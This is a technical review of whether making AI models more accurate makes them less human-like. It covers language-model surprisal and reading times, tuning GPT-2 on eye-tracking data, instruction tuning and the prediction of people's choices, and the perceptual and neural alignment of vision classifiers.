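The entropy $H(p)$ measures how divided people are, and no choice of $q$ can reduce it. The divergence is zero only when $q = p$. Training on people's choices therefore moves $q$ towards $p$. Training on correct answers moves it towards 1, which is the same target only if everyone answers correctly.

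How much accuracy a model loses by predicting people depends on how it picks its answer. If the best predictor of people samples its answer at random according to its probabilities, it is right 60% of the time. If it always gives its most likely answer, it is right every time on this question.

The result reverses when most people are wrong. If 40% of people choose the right answer, the best predictor is right 40% of the time when it samples an answer and never when it gives its most likely one. Choosing the most likely answer works like a majority vote, which removes scattered errors but keeps shared ones. The table applies this to a test with 80 questions that 60% of people get right and 20 that 40% get right.

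| | The 80 questions | The 20 questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Best predictor of people, sampling | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Best predictor of people, likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Model 99% sure of the right answer, sampling | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Model 99% sure of the right answer, likeliest answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect predictor of people can thus score 24 points higher than the average person but 20 points lower than a model that gives the correct answers. Sampling reduces accuracy more in long answers, because errors accumulate. If people get each step of a ten-step calculation right 90% of the time, a model that samples each step as a person would, and never corrects itself, gets the right result only 35% of the time.

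The argument applies only to a model's probabilities for a single prompt. A model could still give the right answer a probability of 60% when the prompt describes a participant in an experiment and 99% when a user wants to know the answer. Predicting which questions people get wrong may even require knowing the answers. But tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so a model that learns to reproduce mistakes in one setting might make them in another, and only experiments can determine how often that happens.

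### Why better language models can fit reading times worse

Reading is a useful test because language models are first trained to predict the next word, and readers seem to anticipate words too. According to surprisal theory, the effort needed to process a word is proportional to its surprisal, $-\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

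Here, the equivalent of a correct answer is the word that actually comes next. Researchers measure a model's skill by its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

To find out whether surprisal predicts reading times, researchers fit a regression such as

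$$t_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i + \beta_2 f_i + \beta_3 \ell_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the time people spent on word $i$, $s_i$ is the word's surprisal in context, $f_i$ is its surprisal based on frequency alone, $\ell_i$ is its length and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. They then fit the regression again without $s_i$ and compare the two:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{LL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log p(t_i \mid \text{with } s_i) - \log p(t_i \mid \text{without } s_i)\big].$$

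A higher value means the model's surprisal better predicts how long people take to read each word. Both versions have to include word frequency and length because people read rare and long words slowly in any context.

Early comparisons suggested that skill and human-likeness improve together. In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell found that models' fit to reading times rose steadily as their perplexity fell. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite among 17 larger models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, which had between about 125 million and 66 billion parameters. They used one dataset from 181 people who read ten stories and another of eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model fit both datasets best, and the fit got worse as the models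 grew.

Names were a large part of the problem. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, so the regression predicts that people will read the word quickly, but names tend to slow readers down. On the names, nouns and adjectives that drove the trend, the largest and smallest models typically differed by more than 2 bits of surprisal (2 bits is a factor of four in probability). To compensate, the regression gave surprisal a larger coefficient, and then overestimated how long people spent on common words such as conjunctions.

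Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation*, traced larger models' poorer fit to reading times to rare words. They divided the words in four reading datasets into five groups by frequency and found that model size hurt the fit most in the rarest group. They also examined saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training. For roughly the first two billion tokens, models of all sizes had similar surprisal values, and learning rare words improved the fit. After that, the larger models kept getting better at predicting rare words, and their fit to reading times declined.

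When Oh and colleagues shortened the text that the models could see, surprisal on rare words rose most in the larger models, which had evidently been using clues from further back. This matches the argument that the two goals are different, since a model learning to predict text first becomes more like a human reader and then becomes better than one at prediction. Binz and colleagues cite a similar pattern in image models.

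Two studies from 2026 complicate this account. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect very simple statistics. An n-gram model predicts a word from only the $n-1$ words before it, which is one word for a bigram model and two for a trigram model. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eyes need 110 to 150 milliseconds of that to prepare the next movement. The N400, a brain response that researchers associate with activating a word's meaning, occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person first sees the word. The eyes therefore often must move on before a reader could combine the latest words with everything that came earlier.

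Michaelov and Levy found that single-word frequencies and bigrams correlated most strongly with reading times, and that the correlation weakened as n-grams got longer. They then compared copies of three families of neural models saved throughout training. The copies whose surprisal was most like that of n-grams also tended to correlate best with reading times. Across the Pythia models, for one measure of reading time, the correlation between similarity to n-grams and similarity to reading times was 0.99.

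This evidence is correlational, because copies from early in training differ from later ones in many ways besides their likeness to n-grams. Michaelov and Levy also cite experiments in which restricting a model's context improved its fit, which supports their proposal more directly. However, they cite other work in which stronger models predicted the N400 better. Whether a more capable language model is more human-like can therefore depend on the measure.

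In the other study, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the trend depends on what people read. They trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three eye-tracking datasets. The table shows how much the models' surprisal late in training improved predictions of total reading time. The totals depend on the amount of data, so they are comparable only within a row.

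| Dataset | Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP | News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO | Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model fit best on the novel but was clearly the worst on the encyclopedia-style passages. A medium-sized model fit best on the news reports.

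The n-gram account explains only part of this difference. As training continued, the largest model's surprisal became less like trigram surprisal by the same amount on the novel and the news reports. But its fit to total reading time ended 3% below its peak on the novel and 24% below its peak on the news reports. Genre might matter, but Zhu and colleagues had only one work of fiction, so they could not separate its genre from its other features. Their results do show that better text prediction does not always make a model less like a reader.

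### Tuning GPT-2 on reading times

All these comparisons involve models that differ in size or training, so they can't show what happens when someone deliberately makes a given model more human-like. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, did this by tuning GPT-2 directly on reading times. Their objective, which training maximizes, is

$$J(\theta) = -\min_{\beta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(t_n - x_{\theta,n}^{\top}\beta\big)^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\big].$$

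Here $t_n$ is the reading time of word $n$, and $x_{\theta,n}$ contains the word's surprisal under the model, its frequency-based surprisal and its length. The first term is the negative of the best possible regression's error, so smaller errors give a higher reward. The second is a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, averaged over contexts $c$, with the original GPT-2 as the reference model.

For any set of surprisals, the best regression coefficients follow from a standard formula,

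$$\beta^* = (X^\top X + \rho I)^{-1}X^\top t,$$

where $X$ stacks the values of $x_{\theta,n}$ for all the words, $t$ stacks the reading times, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\rho$ is a tiny constant that makes sure the inverse exists. Each training step can therefore refit the regression and then adjust the model's weights so that even the best regression makes smaller errors. DPO builds a model of people's choices into its objective in a similar way.

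Kiegeland and colleagues used three sizes of GPT-2, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Their data came from three eye-tracking collections:

- Dundee, in which ten people read newspaper articles
- Provo, in which 84 people read 55 short passages of fiction and non-fiction
- ZuCo, in which groups of 12 and 18 people read film reviews and sentences from Wikipedia.

They tuned models on each collection and tested them on held-out text from all three, repeating each run with three random seeds. They tried $\lambda$ values of 0, 5, 50 and 500. The penalties had to be this large because the errors are in squared milliseconds and can reach the thousands.

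As a control, they also replaced the real reading times with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The table shows the largest percentage gain in $\Delta_{\mathrm{LL}}$ reached during tuning, using training and test text from the same collection. Each figure is an average over the three model sizes.

| Collection | Real reading times, $\lambda = 0$ | Real reading times, $\lambda = 500$ | Random reading times |
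|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 44% | 28% | 4% |
| Provo | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| ZuCo | 61% | 35% | 3% |

Taking the largest gain makes every condition look better, because the researchers checked the test data about 100 times in each run and the best result may be partly luck. In the control, which indicates how much luck might contribute, the largest gain for any model and pair of collections was 9%, well below the gains from real reading times in the table.

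Transfer between collections was less reliable. Without the penalty, models tuned on Dundee improved by 12 to 37% on ZuCo, but models tuned on ZuCo improved by only 2 to 6% on Provo, which is within the range of the control. The absolute gains were also small. For the largest model on Dundee, $\Delta_{\mathrm{LL}}$ rose from 0.0063 to 0.0098 per word.

The models generally became worse at predicting text as their fit to reading times improved. They also scored slightly lower on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and on BLiMP, which tests whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Earlier studies had reported gains on language tasks from using eye-tracking and brain recordings, but Kiegeland and colleagues saw none. A stronger KL penalty limited the rise in perplexity but also reduced the gains in fit. Even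 at $\lambda = 500$, the models did somewhat worse on the language tests.

The tuned models also often wrote more repetitively. Kiegeland and colleagues had them continue 500 short openings from news articles and calculated the share of distinct words in each continuation. For GPT-2 Large, tuning on Provo without a penalty cut that share from 85% to 69%. Tuning on ZuCo left it at 85%, although ZuCo produced the largest gains in fit.

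This difference suggests that human-likeness itself did not cause the repetition. The Provo training set had only about 56 sentences, so 5,000 single-sentence steps would have trained the model on each one roughly 90 times. The ZuCo set had about eight times as many sentences. Repeated training on very little text could explain the damage even if reading like a person does not conflict with writing well.

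The random control could have helped to settle this, but Kiegeland and colleagues report only that tuning on random numbers did not improve the model's fit to reading times, not whether it raised perplexity or lowered grammar scores as much as tuning on human data did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this method of making GPT-2 more human-like also makes it a worse language model, but weak evidence that the human data caused the loss.

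GPT-2 dates from 2019, and it is unclear whether newer models would behave the same way. Michaelov and Levy compared existing models, and Zhu and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary text, so neither study repeated the intervention.

### Tuning for correct answers and predicting people worse

If the two goals conflict, training a model to be a better assistant should make it worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues tested this with Psych-201, their dataset of psychology experiments. They compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with tuned versions, and scored both on data from participants set aside for testing.

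They report the differences as Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores. They calculated it separately for each experiment and then averaged the results. A positive value here means the tuned model predicted people worse than its base model did.

| Comparison with the base model | Average $d$ |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.11 |
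| Reasoning models | 0.14 |
| Vision models | 0.07 |

The base model scored better than the tuned model in almost every direct comparison, but the effect is small. If the scores were normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the tuned model was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Reasoning training had the largest effect, as expected if training for correct answers causes the loss. The result for vision models fits this explanation less well, because learning to process images has no obvious connection with answering text questions correctly. That result would suggest that any further training causes some of the loss, unless the vision models had also learned to follow instructions.

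The gap has grown across generations of Qwen models. For instruction-tuned versions, the average $d$ was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These figures compare each model with its own base, and the base models were getting better at predicting people, so a wider gap does not by itself mean that the newest tuned models predict people worse than older ones did.

The improvement in the base models also counts against a strong version of the different-goals view, in which ability always conflicts with predicting people. If that were true, stronger base models should have become less human-like, as larger models often did with reading times. Much of what people do in experiments is sensible, so a model that understands the tasks better can probably predict more of it.

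The loss may occur because tuned models are too confident. Extra confidence can raise the NLL without changing a model's most likely answer, as in the 60% example. If overconfidence were the whole explanation, tuned models should predict people's choices as often as base models do when the score counts only the most likely answer.

Binz and colleagues checked this on the experiments with a fixed set of options, and the tuned models still did worse. Their most probable answers had therefore changed, and the new ones matched fewer human choices. This would happen if tuning corrected mistakes that most people make. If 60% of people choose the same wrong answer and 40% choose the right one, a model that switches from the wrong answer to the right one matches 40% of people instead of 60%. Overconfidence may still account for part of the rise in NLL.

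The loss appeared in every area of psychology that Binz and colleagues examined and was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. They suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that reasoning training then replaces these with correct answers. Psycholinguistic tasks may suffer because tuning moves a model away from its original objective of predicting human language. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. It measured how well the models predicted people's choices, not whether the models' own answers were correct, so it cannot show that the models became more accurate as they became less like people.

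Binz and colleagues also tried to recover the lost fit by adding an invented interview before each task, with facts about the participant such as age, nationality and education. This had almost no effect on base or instruction-tuned models, with $d$ between −0.02 and 0.02. Such prompts did not help the models predict individuals, though they may still make a model's answers look more like those of a population.

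Binz and colleagues describe an alignment tax that reduces a model's skill at predicting people, even though its scores on mathematics or programming may rise at the same time. They add that existing methods for reducing the tax do not seem to protect this skill. That claim goes further than their evidence, because they tested released models and did not test whether a method such as model averaging helped. They also found that Centaur, a model tuned on human choices, predicted people better on new tasks, so post-training does not have to cause this loss.

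### Evidence that tuning can bring models closer to people

Binz and colleagues cite reading research as further support, stating that base models predict reading times better than their instruction-tuned versions. In the study they cite, *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) report more cautiously that instruction tuning often worsens the fit, but not consistently. When they used surprisal to predict reading times, the tuned version did better than its base model in eight of ten comparisons within the Llama 2 and Falcon families. The GPT-3.5 models did worse than GPT-3 in all four comparisons. The results for Llama 2 looked considerably worse when they used entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is before it sees the next word.

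A more consistent pattern appeared when Kuribayashi and colleagues took perplexity into account. Instruction tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. On the Dundee articles, it raised the perplexity of the smallest Llama 2 model from 76 to 153. Among base models, higher perplexity went with a better fit to human reading times. In 32 of 34 comparisons, however, the tuned models fit worse than that trend predicted for their perplexity, so higher perplexity alone is evidently not enough to improve the fit.

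Judgements about word meaning provide clearer evidence on the other side. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which people decided which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. At least 17 people judged each of the 2,539 sets of three words the researchers analysed. Most people chose "meow" over "rat" as closer to "cat", while every base model chose "rat".

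The researchers compared the base models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each word, instead of asking the models for an answer. They counted the word with the more similar numbers as the model's choice. They did this at every layer of 32 models and reported the layer whose choices agreed best with the majority of people.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
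|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B | 59% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 82% |
| OpenELM 1.1B | 81% | 80% |

Instruction tuning greatly increased agreement for the Minitron and Qwen models, increased it less for Gemma, and never significantly reduced it. With more than 2,500 sets of words, chance cannot explain an increase of 13 points. For comparison, an average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time.

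These results don't contradict those of Binz and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Only people's judgements can settle whether a cat is closer to a rat or to a meow, so the majority's choice is in effect the correct answer, and being human-like doesn't conflict with being right. Linhardt and colleagues also studied internal representations, while Binz and colleagues studied output probabilities. Smaller models' answers often didn't reflect what their representations contained. When asked in words, the tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B agreed with the majority only 44% of the time, compared with 80% for its representations.

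Matching the majority is also easier than predicting how people divide. Linhardt and colleagues tested whether a model's representations favoured one word more clearly when people agreed more strongly. The correlation was below 0.4, even for models that matched the majority about as often as an average person does.

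## Accuracy and human-likeness in vision models

Experiments that tune a language model directly on human data, such as the one on GPT-2, are rare. Vision research has a longer record, because many developers train networks on the same task and researchers can compare hundreds of them. The task is to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A network's accuracy is the share of new photographs it puts in the right category. On some measures, networks became more human-like as accuracy rose and then less so as it rose further, while on others accuracy made almost no difference.

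### How researchers score human-likeness in vision

One common test concerns small differences in appearance. In BAPPS, a dataset of image patches, people see an original patch $x$ and two distorted versions of it, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and pick the version that looks closer to the original. One version might be blurred and the other discoloured. An image classifier can't answer this question directly, so Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, computed an answer from its internal representations. For most networks, the distance between two patches is

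$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\tilde y^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\tilde y^{\,l}_{hw}(x_0)\big\|^2,$$

where $\tilde y^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the normalized list of numbers that the network computes at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The network's choice is the version at the smaller distance. Write $d_0$ and $d_1$ for the distances from the original to the two versions, and $p$ for the share of raters who chose $x_1$. The network then earns $p$ if $d_0 > d_1$, $1-p$ if $d_1 > d_0$, and one half for a tie. The perceptual score is the average over all the items, times 100.

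If four of five raters chose $x_1$, a network that also chooses it scores 0.8, and one that doesn't still scores 0.2. This narrows the range of scores. Random choices score 50, an untrained network scored 64.3, and Kumar and colleagues give 73.9 as the upper bound for people, who often disagree with one another.

Other researchers use human ratings. The TID2013 dataset contains 25 photographs, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and observers' average rating of how different each distorted picture looks from the original. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) measured how far each distortion moved a network's final representation and correlated the ranking of those distances with the ranking of the ratings. A network does well if the distortions that move its representation most are the ones people notice most.

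A more semantic test shows people photographs of three different objects and asks for the odd one out. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared neural networks' choices with 1.46 million human responses from the THINGS collection, which covers 1,854 kinds of object. They found the two photographs with the most similar representations in a network and counted the third as its choice. Guessing would match people a third of the time, and because people disagree with each other, no method could match them more than about 67% of the time.

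Neuroscientists instead test whether a network can predict brain activity. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from electrodes in two monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. The researchers fitted a regression to predict each neuron's responses from a layer of the network, and tested it on an image left out of the fitting. They divided the correlation between predicted and actual responses by a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows. A correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.8 would give a score of 0.5. This score measures likeness to primate vision without relying on anyone's judgement.

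### A perceptual score that peaks at moderate accuracy

Early image classifiers such as AlexNet, from 2012, matched people's choices on BAPPS better than formulas that engineers had designed for the purpose, and more accurate classifiers tended to score higher. Kumar and colleagues tested this trend by training 722 networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the BAPPS patches. BAPPS scores rose with accuracy at first, peaked among classifiers that got only about 20 to 40% of the pictures right, and then fell.

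ResNet-18 reached 52.0% accuracy and a perceptual score of 68.5. EfficientNet-B5 was more accurate, at 66.3%, but its perceptual score was only 67.2. ResNet-6, a six-layer network, had a perceptual score of 69.1, slightly above AlexNet's 68.9. Among standard networks beyond the accuracy at which perceptual scores peak, accuracy and perceptual score had a correlation of −0.84.

Networks of different designs differ in many ways besides accuracy, so Kumar and colleagues also changed one setting at a time in five networks. The table shows the largest gain in perceptual score from each change. A ViT (vision transformer) is a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

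| Network | Default score | Fewer training steps | Different weight decay | Central crops | Narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | +1.9 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| ViT-B/8 | 67.6 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| ViT-L/4 | 67.9 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

Stopping training early raised every network's perceptual score. ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 peaked within the first few passes through the training data. ResNets peaked at an accuracy of 15 to 25%, and vision transformers peaked later, at 40 to 50%. The ResNets' training schedule made their accuracy jump in steps, and their perceptual scores dropped at the same points. ResNet-200's score peaked 5.2 points above the untrained network's 64.3, then fell by 1.9 points, more than a third of that gain, over the rest of training.

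The default values of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave the best accuracy and, for the ResNets and ViT-B/8, the worst perceptual scores. Raising or lowering the penalty improved the perceptual score and reduced accuracy. Since opposite changes had the same effect, the penalty probably didn't affect perceptual scores directly.

Lower accuracy did not always raise the perceptual score. Training ViT-L/4 on the centre of each picture instead of on random crops reduced its accuracy to below the level at which its perceptual score peaked, and the score fell too. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, lowered both accuracy and the perceptual score. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less sure of each label, lowered the score of the two larger ResNets and hardly affected the other networks. It changed accuracy too little to show whether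 the same curve would appear.

Kumar and colleagues could not explain the trade-off. It persisted when they compared whole images instead of matching positions, and when they used only the best layer. Networks with low perceptual scores were not consistently less sensitive to distortions or more reliant on fine detail. Training on fewer categories narrowed but did not close the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200.

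Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 with the TID2013 ratings. They drew on a public collection of over 50,000 vision transformers whose training differed in known ways. Larger models matched the ratings less well. Training on 13 million different images instead of 1.3 million made little difference when the total number of images seen stayed the same. But showing a model the same images more often reduced the match, most of all in the largest models.

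The paper attributes the effect of repetition to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely. But stronger data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, and stronger regularisation, which includes dropout, also made the models match people's ratings less well, even though both normally reduce overfitting. Kumar and colleagues saw no overfitting in any of their sweeps. Augmentation may reduce the match more directly, because it trains a model to give the same answer however a picture has been altered, while the raters were judging those alterations.

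### Better classifiers and the visual cortex

For years, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted neural responses better. Linsley and colleagues tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found that this trend had reversed. As ImageNet accuracy improved, predictions of responses in the inferior temporal cortex got worse. Data from 104 networks on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of the brain, showed the same pattern in three other sets of recordings. Each monkey's recordings covered only 14 images, but the researchers showed every image at many positions to find which parts the neurons responded to. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues that usually accompany faces, whereas the most accurate networks often responded to the background.

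In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) put the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% ImageNet accuracy. They found a similar reversal when they compared the image regions that networks relied on with those that people had marked as useful for recognising the object. None of the design or training features they examined explained why some of the more accurate networks predicted neural responses better than others.

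Some of the examples look more like a plateau than a decline. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies ImageNet pictures more accurately than people do, predicted IT responses about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

A plateau is also what Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. Instead of comparing networks that other developers had released, they trained over 600 themselves under controlled conditions. They fitted the relation between computing power $C$ and the match to primates, $S$, as

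$$S_{\text{brain}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06},$$

with $C$ in units of $10^{13}$ operations. The match to brain recordings levels off at 0.48. The second formula describes how well a network reproduces the pattern of primates' confusions between objects, and it keeps rising towards a perfect match, though extremely slowly. Halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computing power.

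Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended the comparison to eight datasets, including brain scans of people, and again found that the match levelled off. Networks from other developers, which they had not used for the fit, followed the same curves. But with positive constants, curves of this form can only rise and flatten, so they cannot show a gentle decline, although they would fit badly if the match fell steeply. The two groups agree on the more important point that, beyond a certain level, better classification has stopped producing better models of the visual cortex.

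### Training data and objective matter more than accuracy

Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.099) across all their networks between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people on the odd-one-out test. The test's format does not explain this result, since more accurate networks did much better on similar triplets that had a correct answer, with two images from the same broad category.

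Size and architecture made little difference either, but the training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, did. Versions of the same network, ResNet-50, agreed with people to quite different degrees when trained with different objectives, while different architectures trained with the same objective scored alike. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on much larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, generally agreed with people better. Among the caption-trained networks, the more accurate ones agreed with people less, but this trend reversed slightly after researchers fitted a linear transformation of each network's representations to human choices. The small negative trend may therefore reflect how the networks arranged the information rather than whether they contained it.

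Two studies from 2026 changed the objective deliberately. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, replaced ImageNet's 1,000 categories with as few as two. To make the new labels, they took an existing network's representations of every picture and found the directions along which these varied most. They split the pictures at the median along each direction, so three directions gave eight groups. They then trained new networks from scratch to sort pictures into those groups.

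Networks trained to sort pictures into eight groups matched activity in the higher visual areas of people and monkeys at least as well as networks trained on 1,000 categories. They were also clearly better at matching the similarities that people perceive between the THINGS objects, with an improvement for 82% of the individual objects. Networks trained with coarse labels on even 10,000 pictures matched people's perceptions better than networks trained with 1,000 categories on about a million pictures.

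When Mehta and Bonner grouped images by their raw pixels, which mostly reflect colour and brightness, the trained networks resembled the brain less than an untrained network did. Having few categories is therefore not enough, because the categories also have to draw useful distinctions. The best labels came from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which might have passed on something of how people describe the world. But networks trained on eight groups that the researchers defined by hand (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) also matched human similarity judgements better than networks trained on the 1,000 categories, though by a smaller margin.

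A label with eight possible values carries at most 3 bits of information, and one with 1,000 carries at most about 10. A network trained only on the eight groups has not learned to tell a beagle from a foxhound. Mehta and Bonner accept that such fine distinctions take further learning, and suggest teaching broad distinctions first and fine ones afterwards. Their experiment does not show whether the network would remain human-like after the second stage, which is the important question here.

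Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied a different part of the objective. Discriminative training teaches a network to predict the label $y$ of a picture $x$. Generative training teaches it which pictures are likely in the first place. They trained the same architecture on a mixture of the two,

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid x)] + \alpha\,c\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)],$$

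where $c$ keeps the two parts on a comparable scale. At $\alpha=0$ the network only classifies, and at $\alpha=1$ it only models pictures.

On all six tests, the most human-like network was a mixture. The best $\alpha$ was 0.5 to 0.6 for most tests, but about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do and 0.8 for matching how people's labels split on ambiguous pictures. On BAPPS, a mixture scored highest at choosing the closer patch.

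The researchers' method of choosing the best network may favour intermediate values of $\alpha$. They took the network closest to the human reference on each test's plot, and several of the plots combined human-likeness with accuracy, which suffers when a network gets little training in classification. In one test, pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and people nearly always classify them by shape. The networks relied on shape steadily more as $\alpha$ rose, so that measure alone did not peak at an intermediate value. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a single trade-off between accuracy and human-likeness, because the best objective depended on which human behaviour the researchers wanted to match.

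### Why the measures disagree

*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of likeness to human or animal vision. The average correlation between the measures was only 0.198, and some pairs were negatively correlated. A model that does well on one measure is therefore only slightly more likely to do well on another.

Low-level and semantic tests differ most clearly in what information a network must keep to do well on them. A classifier should label a picture of a cat "cat" even when the picture is blurred, so training rewards it for treating sharp and blurred pictures alike. A person comparing patches has to notice the blur. Ignoring blur helps on the odd-one-out test, which is only about which objects belong together. This difference would explain why the representations that best match people's low-level judgements come from the middle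 layers of small networks, while those that best match the odd-one-out judgements come from the last layers. It can't be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues found no consistent link between a network's perceptual score and its sensitivity to distortions.

Semantic tests can also conflict with accuracy, but for a different reason. To separate 1,000 categories, a network has to distinguish many things that people regard as similar, such as breeds of dog. Mehta and Bonner found that people's judgements form clear clusters for animals, food and vehicles, and that these clusters were much less distinct in networks trained on 1,000 categories.

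Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, give another reason to keep the two kinds of test separate. They asked 377 people to locate or describe what parts of six vision transformers respond to. People understood a network better if it agreed with human judgements about broad categories, but agreement about fine visual detail made no clear difference. The study also reports that how well people understood a network was unrelated to its performance on visual tasks. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only six networks and one of the correlations the study counts as absent was −0.77.

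Some measures conflict with accuracy by construction. Error consistency, for example, measures whether a network and a person are right and wrong about the same pictures, beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_m a_h + (1-a_m)(1-a_h).$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which the model and the person are both right or both wrong, and $a_m$ and $a_h$ are their respective accuracies. If the person is right 80% of the time, a model that is also right 80% of the time can reach a $\kappa$ of 1. A model with 90% accuracy can reach at most 0.62, and one that is always right scores 0, because it has no errors to match. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out this built-in trade-off. The paper also shows that blurring the test pictures greatly increases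 both error consistency and the preference for shape, without changing the network's weights.

### What carries over to language models

Most of these networks learned only to classify pictures. Their results show that making a network more accurate can make it less human-like, on some measures and past a certain point. The claim about tuning is instead that making a capable model more human-like will make it less capable. A correlation across networks can't establish this, because there may be several ways to make a network more human-like, and only some of them may reduce accuracy.

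Kumar and colleagues raised the perceptual score mainly by shrinking networks or stopping their training early, which makes them worse classifiers. Nearly all the resulting networks lay close to the Pareto frontier for standard networks, so a higher score came with a predictable loss of accuracy. But no network on that frontier had learned from human judgements, so the frontier is weak evidence about how much accuracy networks would lose if they were made more human-like by training on human data.

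In a small experiment of the second kind in the same paper, Kumar and colleagues left the networks unchanged and trained one extra linear layer to match people's choices on BAPPS. The gap in perceptual score between ResNet-6 and the far more accurate ResNet-200 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8. Muttenthaler and colleagues' linear transformation likewise improved agreement with people about objects it had not been fitted to, and on two other datasets. Accurate networks evidently retain much of the information behind human judgements. Reading it out with an added layer does not reduce accuracy, because the original classifier is still there. Tuning a language model, however, usually changes the model's own weights, which can cause forgetting.

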